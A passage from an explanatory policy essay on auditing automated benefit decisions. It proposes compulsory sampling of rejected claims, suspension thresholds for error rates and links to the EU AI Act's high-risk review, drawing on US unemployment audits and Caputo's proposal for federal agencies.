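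This remedy works equally well whether a clerk, a fixed rule or an AI makes the decision. But it does little for someone who never replies, and it wouldn't have helped the Medicaid children whose parents ignored the form.

Compulsory sampling would help find those people. The US Department of Labor already requires states to audit denied unemployment claims, and those audits revealed Georgia's errors. Caputo proposes a related approach for AI in federal agencies, in which courts would defer to an agency that had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The agency would keep a file on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and some updates would require new procedure. Caputo expects the cost to grow more slowly than the number of decisions, because one evaluation can cover many decisions.

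Neither the federal audit nor Caputo's proposal goes as far as sampling rejections in every risk tier. A rule requiring such sampling could apply to any check that can stop a claim and require a new sample whenever a major update makes the old one out of date. Reviewing the worked audit's sample of 400 would take about 800 hours, half the time a clerk would need to read all 10,000 rejected files. An office with only 50 rejections a year could review them all.

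Sampling finds errors but doesn't correct them, so someone has to act on the results. A regulator could let a check start in the low tier and suspend automated rejection if the share of wrong rejections passed, say, 5%. That would give offices a reason to look less carefully for errors, so someone independent should choose the cases and review some of the findings. The threshold should be lower where a rejected applicant can lose the chance of asylum than where the applicant can try again next week.

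The results would also be useful for the yearly review of the high-risk list that the AI Act provides for. The European Commission says its AI Office will keep collecting practical examples from suppliers, authorities and others. Suppliers can already describe a completeness checker and give their reasons for exempting it. If sampling were compulsory, they could also report how many valid claims the checker had turned away.
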